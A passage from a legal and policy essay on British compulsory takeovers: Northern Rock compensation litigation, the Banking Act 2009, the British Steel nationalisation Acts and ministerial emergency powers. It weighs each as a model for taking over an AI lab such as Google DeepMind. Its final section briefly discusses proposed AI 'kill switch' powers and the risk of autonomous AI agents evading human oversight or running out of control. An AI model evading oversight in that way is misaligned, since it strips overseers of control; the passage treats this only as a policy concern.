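The tribunal rejected both readings and found Caldwell's work reasonable and professional. The book-value reading was weaker, because it valued Northern Rock's mortgages at a price the bank had no prospect of getting in the markets of early 2008. Harbinger's other reading had some basis in the wording, since the Act mentioned a demand for repayment as one way of withdrawing support, but a lender that has demanded £25 billion and not received it is still financing the borrower. The Court of Appeal upheld the nil valuation in May 2013 (Brick Court Chambers, *Court of Appeal upholds Northern Rock valuation*, 2013).

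### The shareholders' case against the assumptions

Some shareholders had already challenged the assumptions themselves. SRM and RAB, two investment funds registered in the Cayman Islands, together held nearly a fifth of the ordinary shares. They went to the High Court in January 2009 alongside representatives of about 150,000 small shareholders, including Dennis Grainger, a former employee of the bank. They all accepted that the nationalisation was lawful and in the public interest, but argued that the compensation terms failed the fair balance test under Article 1 of Protocol 1.

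The shareholders' best argument was that the valuer had to price a hypothetical bank. The real Northern Rock was open for business, had good mortgages, and had more assets than debts. The stock market valued it at about £379 million immediately before the takeover. The government had no plan to call in its loans and was charging a premium for them. Darling had told MPs that he expected the bank to repay those loans in full, with interest, and that the state would keep all the proceeds when it sold the business. In Strasbourg the shareholders compared the government to someone who rescues perishable goods and deserves a reward, but does not get to keep the goods.

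The government answered that the bank's value depended on public support, which had never belonged to the shareholders. Northern Rock had no right to that support, and the Bank of England could lawfully have demanded repayment at any time. If ministers had nationalised the company on 13 September 2007 instead of lending to it, nobody could have expected them to pay for a going concern. The High Court saw no reason why five months of public lending should increase the compensation. John Kingman, the senior Treasury official on the case, said that if it did, the Treasury would be compensating shareholders for value that public assistance had created.

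The government had the better argument. The shareholders were right that the government would not in practice have let the bank collapse, but it was supporting the bank to protect savers and the financial system. Paying shareholders more because of that support would have charged taxpayers twice. The share price was also weak evidence, because anyone buying in those months was largely betting on what the government would do. SRM and RAB bought several million more shares in February 2008, after the Treasury had published its compensation terms.

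The shareholders also argued that they could reasonably have expected the support to continue, but the judges found no promise that it would. The Bank of England had acted as lender of last resort only four times before Northern Rock, while 31 British banks had failed since the banking crisis of 1973 to 1976.

The shareholders also complained about the regulators. Hector Sants, who ran the Financial Services Authority, had publicly admitted that its supervision of Northern Rock fell short of his standards. The High Court was willing to assume that the shareholders might prove a regulatory failure. But it held that the bank's managers were mainly to blame, that the regulators owed shareholders no duty of care, and that increasing the compensation to reflect official mistakes would amount to awarding damages, when the task was to value the shares.

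The judges took most seriously the argument that the procedure was unfair. In *Katikaridis v Greece* (1996), the Strasbourg court had ruled for landowners who lost part of their property to a road scheme. Greek law cut their compensation because it assumed that a better main road benefits the people beside it. The owners were not allowed to prove otherwise, even though their road was a flyover that had cut off their access. Northern Rock's shareholders said that the valuer of their shares also could not consider the evidence that mattered. The High Court replied that the Greek owners had disputed a fact, whereas everyone agreed that Northern Rock had needed public money. It said Parliament was entitled to adopt a policy of leaving that money out of the price.

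SRM and the others appealed and lost again in July 2009. The two courts differed over the margin of appreciation, the latitude the Strasbourg court allows national authorities. The High Court had been inclined to make the margin fairly narrow, because ministers had chosen nationalisation by comparing its cost with that of the private bids. The Court of Appeal thought it should be wide, because the loans and the takeover were both part of an effort to protect the economy. According to Maitland Chambers' *SRM Global Master Fund LP v Treasury Commisioners (2009)*, the appeal judges held that the assumptions were meant to put shareholders in the position they would have been in without the rescue. The Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal.

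### Grainger in Strasbourg

The shareholders finally took their case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. In *Grainger and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2012), seven judges unanimously declared it inadmissible, meaning it was too weak to go to a full judgment. They agreed that the margin should be wide and asked only whether the terms were "manifestly without reasonable foundation". They found that the terms had an obvious foundation in the policy of avoiding moral hazard, the tendency to take bigger risks when someone else will bear the losses. If Northern Rock's shareholders had profited from the rescue, the managers and owners of other banks might have counted on a rescue too.

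The court suggested, unconvincingly, that the scheme would have let the valuer, Caldwell, make some allowance for official failings if he had thought it right. The High Court had said that this would not be valuation at all, and the scheme required Caldwell only to value the shares. The point did not decide the case, because the court also found that the shareholders had not proved any fault.

*Right Property and Bank Nationalizations*, an American law journal article, argues more broadly that the court deferred completely to the state and should have treated people who had lost their savings differently from investment funds. The High Court had expressed sympathy for the long-term shareholders, but thought that identical shares must have the same value whoever held them. The shareholders could also point to Royal Bank of Scotland and HBOS, two much larger banks that received more than £60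 billion of secret support a year later, in deals that left their shareholders with something. The High Court considered this irrelevant to what Northern Rock had been worth, but it is still a fair complaint about how the government treated different investors.

In 2012, the National Audit Office's *The creation and sale of Northern Rock plc* put the possible net cost to taxpayers at about £2 billion, although the shareholders had described the bank as a bargain. The Treasury had by then split the business in two, relying on a plan from Northern Rock's management that soon proved too optimistic. *Treasury too slow to buy up Northern Rock, says PAC* (Johnstone, 2012) reported that MPs on the Public Accounts Committee said ministers had taken too long to nationalise the bank and had failed to challenge its business plan.

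*Grainger* is a poor precedent for taking a healthy company cheaply. The courts allowed Parliament to exclude value that came from public money when setting compensation. Alphabet pays for Google DeepMind's work, so assuming an end to British state support would barely lower the compensation. An Act could instead require the valuer to assume that Alphabet had stopped paying, but that would exclude value the owner had supplied, and nothing in *Grainger* justifies that.

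### The Banking Act 2009

Before 2008 Britain had no permanent statutory system for dealing with failing banks, according to the official explanatory notes to the Banking Act 2009, which Better Regulation reproduces. The emergency powers expired on 20 February 2009. Parliament had passed the new Act on 12 February, and its main provisions came into force on 21 February, according to *The Banking Act 2009* (2009) by the law firm CMS.

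The 2009 Act originally offered three ways of keeping a failing bank's business going. The Bank of England could sell the business to a private buyer or move it to a bridge bank, a temporary company that the Bank controlled. The Treasury could take the failing bank into temporary public ownership by transferring its shares to a nominee or to a company that the Treasury owned. In March 2023, the Bank of England used its power of sale to transfer the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank to HSBC for £1.

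Ministers have less freedom under these permanent powers than they had in 2008. The regulator must first conclude that the bank is failing or likely to fail, and that nothing else is reasonably likely to save it. The Treasury must also consider public ownership necessary, whereas the earlier Act required only that it seem desirable. The purposes, much the same as before, are to deal with a serious threat to financial stability or to protect the public interest after the Treasury has given assistance. As under the earlier Act, a valuer setting compensation must disregard any actual or potential support from the Treasury or the Bank of England beyond ordinary market lending, and ministers may tell the valuer to assume that the bank is in administration.

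Parliament also developed a minor provision of the 2008 Act into what is now called a continuity obligation. The provision had allowed a transfer order to create new rights and liabilities between a bank and other companies in its group. Northern Rock headed its own group, so it did not depend on a parent company. But many banks are subsidiaries that use computers, offices or staff belonging to a sister company, and the rest of the group could cripple such a bank after a takeover by withdrawing them.

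The 2009 Act therefore requires a bank's former group companies, after a share transfer, to provide the services and facilities the bank needs to operate effectively. After a property transfer, the old bank and its group owe the same duty to whoever has taken over the business. The companies providing the services are entitled to reasonable payment, and the new owner can enforce the duty as though it were a contract. The authorities can also specify which services the group must supply and on what terms.

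Parliament used the 2008 Act as a model when it legislated for steelmakers in 2026. For an AI lab such as DeepMind Technologies, which has no staff of its own, the continuity obligation might be the most useful provision to copy. The drafter would have to specify how much Alphabet must provide. A bank operates effectively if its customers can access their money and make payments, but an AI lab could keep its existing models running with a fraction of the compute it would need to train the next one, and Alphabet would have a strong incentive to offer only that fraction.

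## British Steel: state direction in 2025, public ownership in 2026

The government took over British Steel in two steps, whereas Northern Rock's shareholders lost their bank overnight. Jingye, the Chinese group that owned British Steel, lost control of the company in April 2025 and ownership in July 2026. Parliament passed an Act for each step, and the two Acts together are the current British model for taking over a company against its owner's wishes.

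### Why ministers took control

British Steel's works at Scunthorpe in Lincolnshire has the UK's last two working blast furnaces. Network Rail, which runs the railway tracks, gets 80 per cent of its steel from the company. Jingye bought the business out of insolvency in March 2020 and said it would invest £1.2 billion. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026) notes that Jingye's British holding company recorded paying £30 million in cash for the assets, and that British Steel has made losses since 2021.

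For two years Jingye and the government discussed replacing the blast furnaces with electric ones, which melt scrap and emit less carbon. On 24 March 2025 the government offered £500 million towards the change. Jingye rejected the offer the next day and said it would consult on closing the furnaces, perhaps as early as June. It put British Steel's losses at £700,000 a day. On 28 March officials advised ministers that there was "no affordable solution to maintain steel-making at Scunthorpe" and that they should focus on helping the area cope with the job losses.

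Three days later the Department for Business and Trade learned of cancelled and diverted orders for raw materials. Restarting a cooled blast furnace is costly and complicated, so a shortage of ore could have closed the works before any decision to close it. The department offered to buy the materials itself, but the two sides could not agree.

The department had no budget for a rescue and no legal power to impose one. Parliament met and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act on Saturday 12 April. The department's most senior official, who answers to Parliament for its spending, did not have enough information to confirm that the rescue met the Treasury's standards, so the Secretary of State, Jonathan Reynolds, had to order the rescue in writing.

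### Control without ownership

The 2025 Act covers any business that "consists of or includes the manufacture of steel". The UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill* sets two conditions for using the Act. Assets that the firm uses in England must appear to have fallen out of use, or to be at risk of doing so, and the Secretary of State must consider it in the public interest to keep them in use. The Department for Business and Trade's notes on the Act present these conditions as alternatives, but the Bill joins them with "and".

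After giving the company notice, the Secretary of State can issue written directions to it and its directors. These can require them to sign contracts, hire people, appoint officers, make payments or stay out of insolvency proceedings. Every direction must serve the "continued and safe use" of the assets specified in the notice.

If the company disobeys, or the minister thinks it might, the minister can take control. The minister can then do anything the company or its directors could do for the same purpose, and can enter the site by force. The law treats these actions as the company's own, so a supply contract that officials sign under this power binds the steelmaker, not the government.

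Anyone who ignores a direction without a reasonable excuse risks up to two years in prison, a fine or both. Another company in the same group commits an offence only if it intends to obstruct. The minister can also ask the High Court for an injunction. Nobody can sue a director for breaking a contract on the minister's orders. The minister may compensate a supplier who loses money as a result, and may set up a compensation scheme for the steel company. Both powers are optional, so the Act itself gave Jingye no right to payment for losing control.

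On 12 April the department barred Jingye's representatives from the site and blocked their access to the company's accounts. By the end of January 2026 it had issued 17 instructions on the furnaces, safety, staffing and funding, according to the National Audit Office.

A similar Act for AI would suit a government that wanted a lab to keep running a model on which hospitals or the armed forces depended. It would be less useful against a lab that ministers considered dangerous. The steel Act lets a minister forbid a particular use of an asset only to keep that asset in safe use, so a minister could not rely on it to shut a furnace permanently. Parliament would have to give an AI Act a broader purpose. Officials would also need to be able to operate the lab's systems. At Scunthorpe they could physically enter the site, but much of what DeepMind's researchers rely on belongs to other Alphabet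 companies, some of them abroad.

### What control cost

By 31 January 2026 the department had spent £377 million, a figure the National Audit Office took from the department's accounting system without auditing it. About £359 million went to British Steel and £15 million to advisers. British Steel used £209 million of its share for raw materials, £57 million for staff, £32 million for energy and only about £1 million for investment. The National Audit Office expected the total to reach about £642 million by the end of June and said it could pass £1.5 billion in 2028.

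The government's funding came to £1.2 million a day, well above the daily loss Jingye had reported, though part of it paid for rebuilding stocks. Production still fell short of the plan almost every week. The auditors attributed this partly to old equipment and a lack of spending on maintenance.

The department classed the money for British Steel as a debt to the Crown, which the 2025 Act makes recoverable from the steel company or other companies in its group. But there was no loan agreement, interest rate or repayment date, and the auditors doubted that British Steel could repay it. Recovering the money from Jingye might be difficult too. The recovery clause covers only what ministers spend in connection with taking control, so Jingye could argue that money provided alongside ordinary directions falls outside it.

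Neither side had much reason to want this arrangement to last. Taxpayers were paying to run a business whose shares, and any recovery in their value, belonged to Jingye. Jingye owned a company that it could neither run nor close, and the company's debt to the Crown kept growing. The auditors found that the department had intervened without a clear exit strategy. By 13 May 2026 Peter Kyle, who had succeeded Reynolds, had told the Commons Business and Trade Committee that ministers were "strongly minded" to nationalise, because they could not agree terms with the owner that would be a responsible use of public money (Beyond The Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State* (2026)).

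### The powers in the 2026 Act

Ministers introduced the Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill on 14 May, and it became law on 15 July. Parliament had taken four days over Northern Rock, but it could take two months over this bill because the government was already keeping the furnaces lit under the 2025 Act. Jingye knew nationalisation was coming but could not strip the works, because that Act had also given the department control of the site. The drafters in 1977 had worried about this because owners then had years in which to remove assets. An AI lab's owner would have less to fear from the same sequence, because it could copy the model weights before the first Act passed.

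Like the banking Act of 2008, the 2026 Act gives ministers power over a class of company. A business is in that class if any part of it makes or processes steel. One peer objected that a firm with as little as 1 per cent of its business in steel would qualify, and wanted the Act to cover only firms that deal "predominantly" in it (Westminster Brief's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*). His objection was reasonable, because the wording could cover a carmaker that rolls some of its own steel. But an AI Act might need similar wording to cover Google, which earns most of its money from advertising.

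Before transferring anything, the Secretary of State has to decide that the transfer is necessary in the public interest. The Act lists three areas that count as the public interest but lets ministers rely on others. "Necessary" is stricter than "desirable", which was enough in 2008, so an owner could argue in court that a milder measure would have worked. On 16 July, after the government had tried both negotiation and direction, the business minister Blair McDougall told MPs that nationalisation was "the only viable route forward in the circumstances" (Hansard). The same claim would be harder to defend if the government nationalised an AI lab without first trying to regulate it.

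Ministers can then choose a share transfer or a property transfer. Each takes effect by regulations under the negative procedure, which means the regulations stand unless either House votes to annul them.

The Act also contains continuity obligations like those in the Banking Act 2009, and lets ministers set the payment and other terms by regulations. At the Lords' insistence, both Houses must approve these regulations in advance, unless the minister thinks it necessary to use the "made affirmative" procedure, under which regulations take effect at once but lapse if Parliament does not approve them in time. If a lab depended on its former parent for compute, ministers could use a similar power to set how much the parent had to supply.

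Clause 50 of the Bill let the Secretary of State modify legislation and other law, including law made by judges, in connection with a transfer. A power to change Acts of Parliament by regulations is known as a Henry VIII power. The usual objection to such powers is that Parliament cannot know which laws it is allowing a minister to rewrite. The Lords Constitution Committee, which examines bills for their effect on the constitution, recommended removing this one, according to the UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*, a list of the amendments that peers proposed in July.

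The government has a clear case for keeping the clause, because a steelworks operates under permits, leases and pension rules that were not written for a compulsory transfer, and an overlooked rule could interrupt production. Conservative peers tabled an amendment to delete clause 50, but the clause survived, and ministers used the power immediately, making the *Modification of the Law (British Steel Limited Property Transfer) Regulations 2026* alongside the transfer. The power might be even more useful to ministers taking over an AI lab. If a court doubted whether model weights were property, a minister could make regulations treating them as property for the purposes of the transfer. This also illustrates why the committee objected, because the minister would be settling a question that Parliament has so far left to the courts.

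### What Parliament changed

The 2026 Bill's powers to transfer a company expire after a fixed period, though the Bill originally gave ministers more freedom to extend it. The 2025 Act has no expiry date, but ministers have promised to repeal it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill* (2026) records that the Commons voted down several attempts to tighten the new Bill in June. The Lords succeeded in tightening it in July, and the Commons accepted all their amendments on the 14th (Westminster Brief).

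| Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Cover only businesses that deal mainly in steel | Not adopted |
| Confine the public interest to the three listed areas | Not adopted |
| Require an independent assessment before a transfer | Not adopted |
| Forbid any extension of the powers | Commons rejected it, 81 to 266 |
| Limit each extension to two years, with both Houses' approval | Adopted |
| Make ministers consider the likely cost of a transfer | Adopted |
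| Allow a transfer only if it is value for money | Not adopted |
| Require a Commons vote on spending above £500 million | Commons rejected it, 157 to 287 |
| Delete the power to modify other law | Not adopted |
| Increase scrutiny of continuity terms and enforcement rules | Adopted |
| Make the valuer take account of environmental and safety liabilities | Adopted |

The duty to consider costs came from Lord Fox, a Liberal Democrat, who feared that Parliament was signing a "blank cheque" but accepted that ministers might need to move quickly (Westminster Brief). His compromise is weak because a minister must consider the costs he thinks likely but does not have to publish them or show that the purchase is worth the money. Ministers made the British Steel regulations on the day the Act became law, so they had presumably estimated the costs before the duty existed.

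The amendment on liabilities could make more difference. EUROMETAL's *UK nationalisation bill heads for final Commons consideration* reports that the valuation will have to reflect environmental, pension, and health and safety liabilities. The Scunthorpe site covers about 2,000 acres, and cleaning up after a steelworks is expensive. The Liberal Democrats had gone further in the Commons, proposing that the government pay no compensation until it had published the valuer's estimate of the environmental liabilities (Parallel Parliament's *2nd Allocated Day* (2026)). McDougall did not give a figure when a Conservative MP asked him in July what the clean-up would cost.

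### The transfer on 16 July

The Secretary of State's department made the British Steel Limited Property Transfer Regulations on 15 July. They came into force on 16 July, and ministers laid them before Parliament later that day. The Statutory Instruments Act 1946 normally requires ministers to lay such regulations before they take effect, but makes an exception where they have to take effect sooner. McDougall apologised to the Commons, explaining that the transfer was commercially and diplomatically sensitive and that the government had decided to carry it out outside working hours to keep the business running smoothly (Hansard).

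A Liberal Democrat MP told the House on the same day that his party's amendments required ministers to come back for approval before tabling regulations, but that is true only of some regulations. The transfer needed no vote, and the state already owned the steelworks by the time MPs heard about it. In September, a House of Lords committee drew that House's attention to the regulations as politically or legally important. The joint committee that checks regulations for legal defects considered them twice and raised no concern. The period for objecting ended on 26 October with the regulations still in force (UK Parliament).

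McDougall also told MPs that British Steel was "now owned by the people". More precisely, ministers had used a property transfer, so the state acquired the business while Jingye kept its shares in the old company, British Steel Limited. McDougall did not list what the state had acquired. The transfer seems to have included sites beyond Scunthorpe, because the MP Luke Myer thanked the government on behalf of steelworkers at Skinningrove and at Lackenby on Teesside. To keep making steel without a break, the state would also have needed the stocks, the supply contracts and the workforce.

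McDougall did not explain which debts had stayed with the old company either, and those debts matter more to Jingye than the list of plants. With a share transfer, the government would have owned a company that owed it several hundred million pounds, so it would in effect have owed the money to itself. With a property transfer, the government can leave that debt with the old company, where it remains Jingye's problem.

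### How Jingye could end up with nothing

An example with invented figures shows how the debt affects compensation. Suppose the plant and land are worth £300 million, the clean-up will cost £250 million, and British Steel owes the Crown £600 million. If the state takes the shares, it acquires a company with £300 million of assets and £850 million of liabilities, so the shares are worth nothing. If it instead takes the plant and land with the clean-up liability, but leaves the debt with British Steel, it acquires property worth a net £50 million. Compensation would normally go to British Steel as the former owner, but the Crown could claim the £50 million as a creditor, and Jingye's shares would again be worth nothing.

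Jingye would therefore have to show that the works was worth more than its liabilities and the debt combined, or defeat the Crown's claim to some of the debt. Northern Rock's shareholders lost because the valuer had to assume that state support had ended. British Steel's valuer might value the company at nil without that assumption, because of its losses and debts.

Jingye can argue that it would be unfair to value British Steel as ministers left it, because the government ran the company for the fifteen months before the transfer, ran up the debt and missed its own production targets. This is a reasonable complaint about the debt, since Jingye did not ask for the loans and had planned to stop the losses by closing the furnaces. It is less persuasive about the furnaces, which Jingye had said it could not afford to keep open. Jingye's best case may be for the April 2025 value of the land,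 the rolling mills and the contract with Network Rail, assets that might have fetched something in an orderly closure.

How much of this the valuer can consider will depend on the compensation regulations, which ministers write. The Bill originally allowed those regulations to provide for an independent valuer. A government amendment by Lord Leong required an independent valuer for any valuation, but it also changed the valuer's task from determining an amount of compensation to carrying out a valuation (UK Parliament). The new wording leaves ministers some room to set the rules for turning a valuation into a payment. McDougall had described the role more broadly, as judging what compensation was due, which "could be nil".

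He promised regulations appointing the valuer in the autumn. On 8 September the UK Parliament's list of instruments under the Act contained only the transfer regulations and the regulations modifying other law. Jingye had lost the steelworks nearly eight weeks earlier and still had no domestic scheme under which to claim compensation. By then it was also demanding compensation under international law, according to *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment* (Arnoldi, 2026).

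## Powers British ministers already hold without a new Act

Parliament had to pass new laws for Northern Rock and British Steel because ministers had no power to take either company. They have no general power to take an AI lab either, and the steel Act of 2025 covers only steelmakers. However, ministers hold several older powers that could affect parts of a lab. The oldest is the royal prerogative, what remains of the monarch's power to act without a statute.

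| Power | When ministers can use it | How long it lasts | What the owner is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal prerogative | War or an imminent threat of it | While the danger lasts | Payment for property taken, but not for property destroyed |
| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | An urgent emergency that threatens serious damage in the UK | 30 days, renewable | Whatever the emergency regulations provide |
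| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Someone gains control of a company or asset, at a risk to national security | Until ministers vary or revoke the order | Nothing |
| Patents Act 1977 | The Crown needs a patented invention | Until the patent expires | A sum that the two sides agree or a court sets |
| Industry Act 1975, Part II | A foreign buyer gains control of an important manufacturer | Permanently | Compensation, on terms put before Parliament |

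### The prerogative in wartime

In wartime the royal prerogative lets the Crown take property it needs to defend the country. Ministers relied on this power when they requisitioned the liner *Canberra* in 1982, although Britain had not declared war. Their order promised the owners payment.

In 1916 the War Office took over De Keyser's Royal Hotel in London to house staff of the Royal Flying Corps. It argued that under the prerogative it had no legal duty to pay the hotel. The House of Lords rejected that argument in 1920, because the Defence Act 1842 already let the Crown take land for defence on condition that it paid. The judges held that ministers could not avoid this condition by using the prerogative, an older power, to do the same thing.

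If a minister seized one of Alphabet's data centres under the prerogative, Alphabet could cite the *De Keyser* ruling to argue that the minister had to use the Civil Contingencies Act instead. That Act also deals with war and requisition, but it adds time limits and votes in Parliament. The government could reply that Parliament wrote the Act for civil emergencies and did not mean it to limit the government's power to defend the country. It is hard to say which side would win.

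In the Burmah Oil case, the judges ruled by three to two that the Crown had to pay for property it had destroyed, except for damage in actual fighting. The War Damage Act 1965 reversed that ruling, but it covers only "damage to, or destruction of" property. If soldiers wiped a lab's servers during a war, the owner would have no claim at common law, though it might have one under the Human Rights Act. If they instead took over the data centre to run models for the armed forces, the Crown would probably still have to pay.

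These powers do not help a government that wants to own an important technology in peacetime, and judges will not extend the prerogative to cover that. In a tax case in the 1960s, Lord Justice Diplock said it was "350 years and a civil war too late" for the courts to broaden the prerogative. Even in a war, it is unclear whether ministers could use it to make a company hand over a password or explain how to run its model.

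### Emergency regulations

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations, normally through a formal order that the King makes on their advice. The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare can mean deaths, injuries, or disruption to energy, money, communications or health services. An AI agent disabling hospital computers could therefore cause an emergency, but the sale of a lab to an American company would not count as one.

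The need for regulations must be urgent, and each measure must be proportionate to the emergency. Within those limits, ministers can do almost anything Parliament could do by passing a law. The Act specifically allows them to requisition, confiscate or destroy property "with or without compensation". They could switch off a data centre, seize the disks that hold a model's weights, or ban a company from running the model. They would not have to show that the company had done anything wrong.

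The regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if either House has not approved them within seven days of ministers laying them before Parliament. Ministers can then make new ones. Anything they did under the old regulations remains valid, so in theory a minister could confiscate a lab's shares on the first day and still own them a year later. A court would probably not accept this, because the minister would have to justify permanent ownership as a response to a temporary emergency when temporary control would have dealt with the danger.

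Ministers also have less power to confiscate property "without compensation" than those words suggest. Emergency regulations cannot amend the Human Rights Act, and a court can quash them if they breach Convention rights, even where they change an Act of Parliament. A lab's owner could therefore get a confiscation without payment overturned in a British court, but not if Parliament had ordered it in an Act.

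Ministers cannot use the Act to conscript people or ban strikes. The maximum prison sentence for disobeying regulations made under it is three months, compared with two years under the steel Act of 2025. Ministers have been reluctant to use these powers, and during the Covid-19 pandemic they relied on public health law and a new Act instead.

### Blocking or undoing a sale

Ministers are most likely to use the National Security and Investment Act 2021 on an AI company, because they already use it routinely on business deals. AI is one of 17 sensitive areas in which a buyer must get approval before taking more than a quarter of a company's shares or votes. A deal that goes ahead without approval is void. The 2021 regulations define AI rather narrowly, covering companies that work on it for tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics or for cyber security. Ministers can also examine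 deals that nobody had to notify, so the narrow definition limits them less.

If a deal creates a risk to national security, ministers can block it, attach conditions or undo it. In July 2021 Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese parent, raised its stake in a Welsh chip factory, Newport Wafer Fab, from 14 per cent to 100 per cent. In November 2022 ministers ordered it to sell at least 86 per cent. Nexperia eventually sold the factory to Vishay, an American company, for $177 million.

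The state did not buy the factory, and the Act gives it no power to do so. Ministers can make an owner sell, appoint someone to supervise the business in the meantime and offer financial help afterwards. The government could bid like anyone else, but if it forced a sale to buy a lab cheaply, the owner could argue in court that ministers had used the Act for the wrong purpose. The Act gives the owner no right to compensation, and a forced seller may not get a good price.

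The main obstacle to using the National Security and Investment Act 2021 on Google DeepMind is that ministers need a change of control. They must normally call in a deal for review within six months of learning about it and within five years of its completion. They cannot call in deals completed before 12 November 2020, which rules out Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014. The Act would apply to a future sale of DeepMind and might apply to a reorganisation within Alphabet.

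The Act could also apply to a transfer of model weights, because it covers assets as well as companies. These assets include "ideas, information or techniques" of economic value, such as source code, algorithms and software. Ministers would not have to prove that weights are property in English law. In July 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, although no company was being sold. They might similarly stop DeepMind Technologies from assigning a model to a company abroad. But if another Alphabet company already owns the model, there may be no transfer to stop.

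### Why Crown use of patents does not reach the weights

The Patents Act 1977 lets government departments, and anyone they authorise in writing, use a patented invention for the services of the Crown without the owner's consent. In the best-known example, under an earlier patents Act, the health ministry wanted a cheaper supply of the antibiotic tetracycline than Pfizer, the patent holder, was offering, so in the early 1960s it authorised an importer to supply National Health Service hospitals. The House of Lords ruled in 1965 that this was lawful.

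Google holds patents on neural network designs, so a department could authorise a contractor to build a system that used one of them. The department would have to pay Google, and might also have to compensate it for losing the contract. It would still have to train the system itself, because the Crown gains only the right to use the invention described in the patent. Pfizer's rival could make the same drug from public information, but nobody can reproduce a model's weights from a patent. The department could not demand the weights, the training data or the unpublished methods that made Google's own model work. Copyright protects the code, and the Crown has no equivalent general right to use copyright works.

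### The Industry Act 1975

Outside banking and steel, Part II of the *Industry Act 1975* is the closest thing Britain has to a standing power to nationalise. It is still in force, and in 2022 Parliament raised the retirement age for the president of the Act's arbitration tribunal. A minister told MPs in 1988 that the Part II powers had "never been used" (Hansard, 1988), and the tribunal may never have had a case.

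The Act applies when someone from outside the UK gains control of an important manufacturing business, or seems about to. Control begins at 30 per cent of the votes. A minister can ban the deal, but both Houses must approve the ban within 28 days. If nothing else would protect the national interest, the minister can make a vesting order, which transfers shares or assets to the state. The order needs the Treasury's approval and a vote in each House. Since 1998, the national interest involved has had to concern public policy, public security or public health.

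The legislation addresses several of the problems that later held up the aircraft and shipbuilding bill. A vesting order can cancel transfers the owner made after receiving notice of it. Even if a House sends the draft order to a committee to hear private objections, the order can proceed after 28 days. Once the state has taken 30 per cent of a company, the remaining shareholders can require the state to take their shares too. Ministers must also put the compensation terms before Parliament, under a procedure that lets the people affected petition against those terms.

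These powers would not help with an AI lab, because they apply only to businesses wholly or mainly in manufacturing. The *Industry Act 1975* defines manufacturing by an official 1968 list of industries, and counts research only if it relates to products the business itself makes. The government could argue that training a model makes a product, but DeepMind Technologies earns its money by selling research to the rest of Alphabet, which is hard to describe as manufacturing. The argument would be stronger for a company making AI chips in a British factory. Ministers are also too late for DeepMind, because they have only three months after learning of a change of control to put a vesting order before Parliament.

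### Proposals for an AI emergency power

All these powers predate the current worry that an AI system might itself cause an emergency. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* concluded that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI (the most capable models). The MPs listed ten gaps, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

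The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced in November 2025, comes closest to filling that gap. According to *Regulating data centres*, a guide by the law firm Gowling WLG, the bill would treat certain data centres as essential services and make their operators secure their systems and report serious incidents. Ministers could give directions to regulated companies for reasons of national security. Regulators could also designate critical suppliers, as the minister Kanishka Narayan explained in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*.

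It was less clear whether the Bill covered AI models. In the Lords, Baroness Kidron proposed adding AI products to one of the Bill's definitions in order to find out whether they were already included, according to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, an August 2026 list of amendments.

Some members of both Houses wanted an explicit power to switch systems off. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed letting ministers direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, in an "AI security or operational emergency" (*Alex Sobel's amendment*). Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that the power was meant for catastrophic risks to lives, essential services or national security. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the Lords, calling them a "vital safety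 net" (ITPro's *An AI kill switch only solves half the problem*).

The government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous AI in September 2026. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, which relays a BBC report, it argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere. That argument is good for a model that anyone can download, but less convincing for an AI agent running out of control in a British data centre, where turning off the machines might stop it or at least slow it down. Ministers may have partly accepted this, because a week earlier Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security.

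By October, ministers were prepared to go further on incidents. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs that the government would set up a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents, and would consider using the Bill to protect essential services. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* said this included the risk of autonomous systems evading human oversight. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them recurring. Ministers would set the details later in regulations.

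In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) read the same clause much more broadly, arguing that ministers would have wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and impose sanctions if they refused. A developer could fall within the Bill because an energy company or data centre used its model. Even so, these powers would fall far short of taking over a lab. Her complaint that Parliament had little time to examine so wide a power is fair, since the government introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments.

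Ministers still resist a separate AI law. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports Narayan's claim that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, replied that Narayan had overstated the position. Copyright owners mostly enforce their rights by suing, so even if Narayan were right, copyright law would not give ministers a power to close a lab.

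Jonathan Reynolds ordered the British Steel rescue in 2025, but in December 2026, when he was again business secretary, he told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the most advanced AI models if it legislated alone (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Smith cites research that gives this some support, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States. The concern would be stronger for a takeover of Google DeepMind, because Google could respond by withdrawing its models from British customers.

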